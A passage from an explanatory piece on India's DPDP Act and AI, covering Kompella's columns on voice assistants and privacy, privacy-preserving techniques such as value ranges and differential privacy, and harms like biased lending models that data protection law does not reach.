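The DPDP Act meets the first two of these demands where a company relies on consent. A person who asks a smart speaker a question volunteers that data to get an answer. Having an employee listen to the recording to improve the product serves another purpose and would seem to need separate consent. The Act does less on disclosure. When a company asks for consent, its notice must describe the data and the purpose but need not state where the data will be stored. People who have consented can ask who the company has shared their data with, but they have to know that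 they can ask.

The column is also more cautious about law than Kompella's later work with Cooper. He noted that the Californian bill had already done some good even though it was not law, since Amazon, Apple and Google had begun to let users delete their recordings. He also warned that mishandling either regulation or privacy might delay or halt progress in voice technology. By 2025, he and Cooper worried mainly about governments failing to legislate.

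In a second column, *Digital Assistants and Privacy* (Speech Technology, 30 November 2020), Kompella printed selected answers from GPT-3, as he did in his first BusinessLine column, so the text is not evidence of his opinions. It includes a call for clear disclosure, which resembles his own view, and a remark by GPT-3 that begins "For me, privacy is not something".

Kompella's most recent article on the subject, TechTarget's *Why AI governance and data privacy must be integrated*, is more technical. Written with the editor Tom Walat and updated in June 2026, it describes ways to use data with less risk to privacy. One is to replace exact values with ranges, so that a customer aged 34 becomes one of many in a 30–39 group. Another, differential privacy, adds random noise to the training process or its results, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The article covers American and European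 laws but not the DPDP Act. *How AI governance and data privacy go hand in hand*, the software vendor Monitaur's summary of an earlier version, quotes Kompella as writing that "data governance is at the core of AI governance".

### Harms that data protection does not reach

A lender can govern its data perfectly and still treat people unfairly. Suppose the Jaipur lender charged higher interest in poor districts for years, so more borrowers there fell behind. The model learns from accurate records, used with every customer's consent, that people from those districts are bad risks. It rejects a reliable applicant from one of them. Replacing ages with ranges or adding noise to the data would not help her, because the unfairness comes from the pattern across districts, not from any one person's details.

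The DPDP Act requires data to be complete, accurate and consistent when a company uses it to make a decision about someone. That would help if the software invented a missed payment. Kazia and Kittane make the same point about an employer whose AI fills gaps in a worker's file. But the applicant's address is correct, and the duty concerns the data, not the fairness of the conclusion. The Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR's right not to be subject to certain decisions made entirely by software.

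Indian law comes closest to addressing this problem in its rules for "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that the government singles out for the volume or sensitivity of their data. They must have an independent auditor examine their compliance every year, and must check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights. Kompella has argued for outside auditors of AI, so he might welcome this, but he hasn't commented on it. These rights seem to be mainly those in the Act, such as access and correction, and the Act contains no right to an unbiased decision.

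Other harms fall outside the law because it protects identifiable individuals. ICONnect Blog's *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* questions whether this approach is adequate for algorithms that process data on a large scale. A model built from anonymous statistics can disadvantage a neighbourhood without using anyone's personal data. The public data exemption also weakens protection for women whose own public photographs are used to make sexual deepfakes. They would have to rely on the IT Rules or criminal law instead.

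Financial regulators have gone further. Since February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India has held the firms it regulates responsible for the consequences of relying on AI output, whether they built the system or bought it. IAPP reported that the Reserve Bank's draft guidance on model risk for lenders would also cover many non-bank finance companies and models from outside suppliers. Employers outside finance have no comparable regulator.
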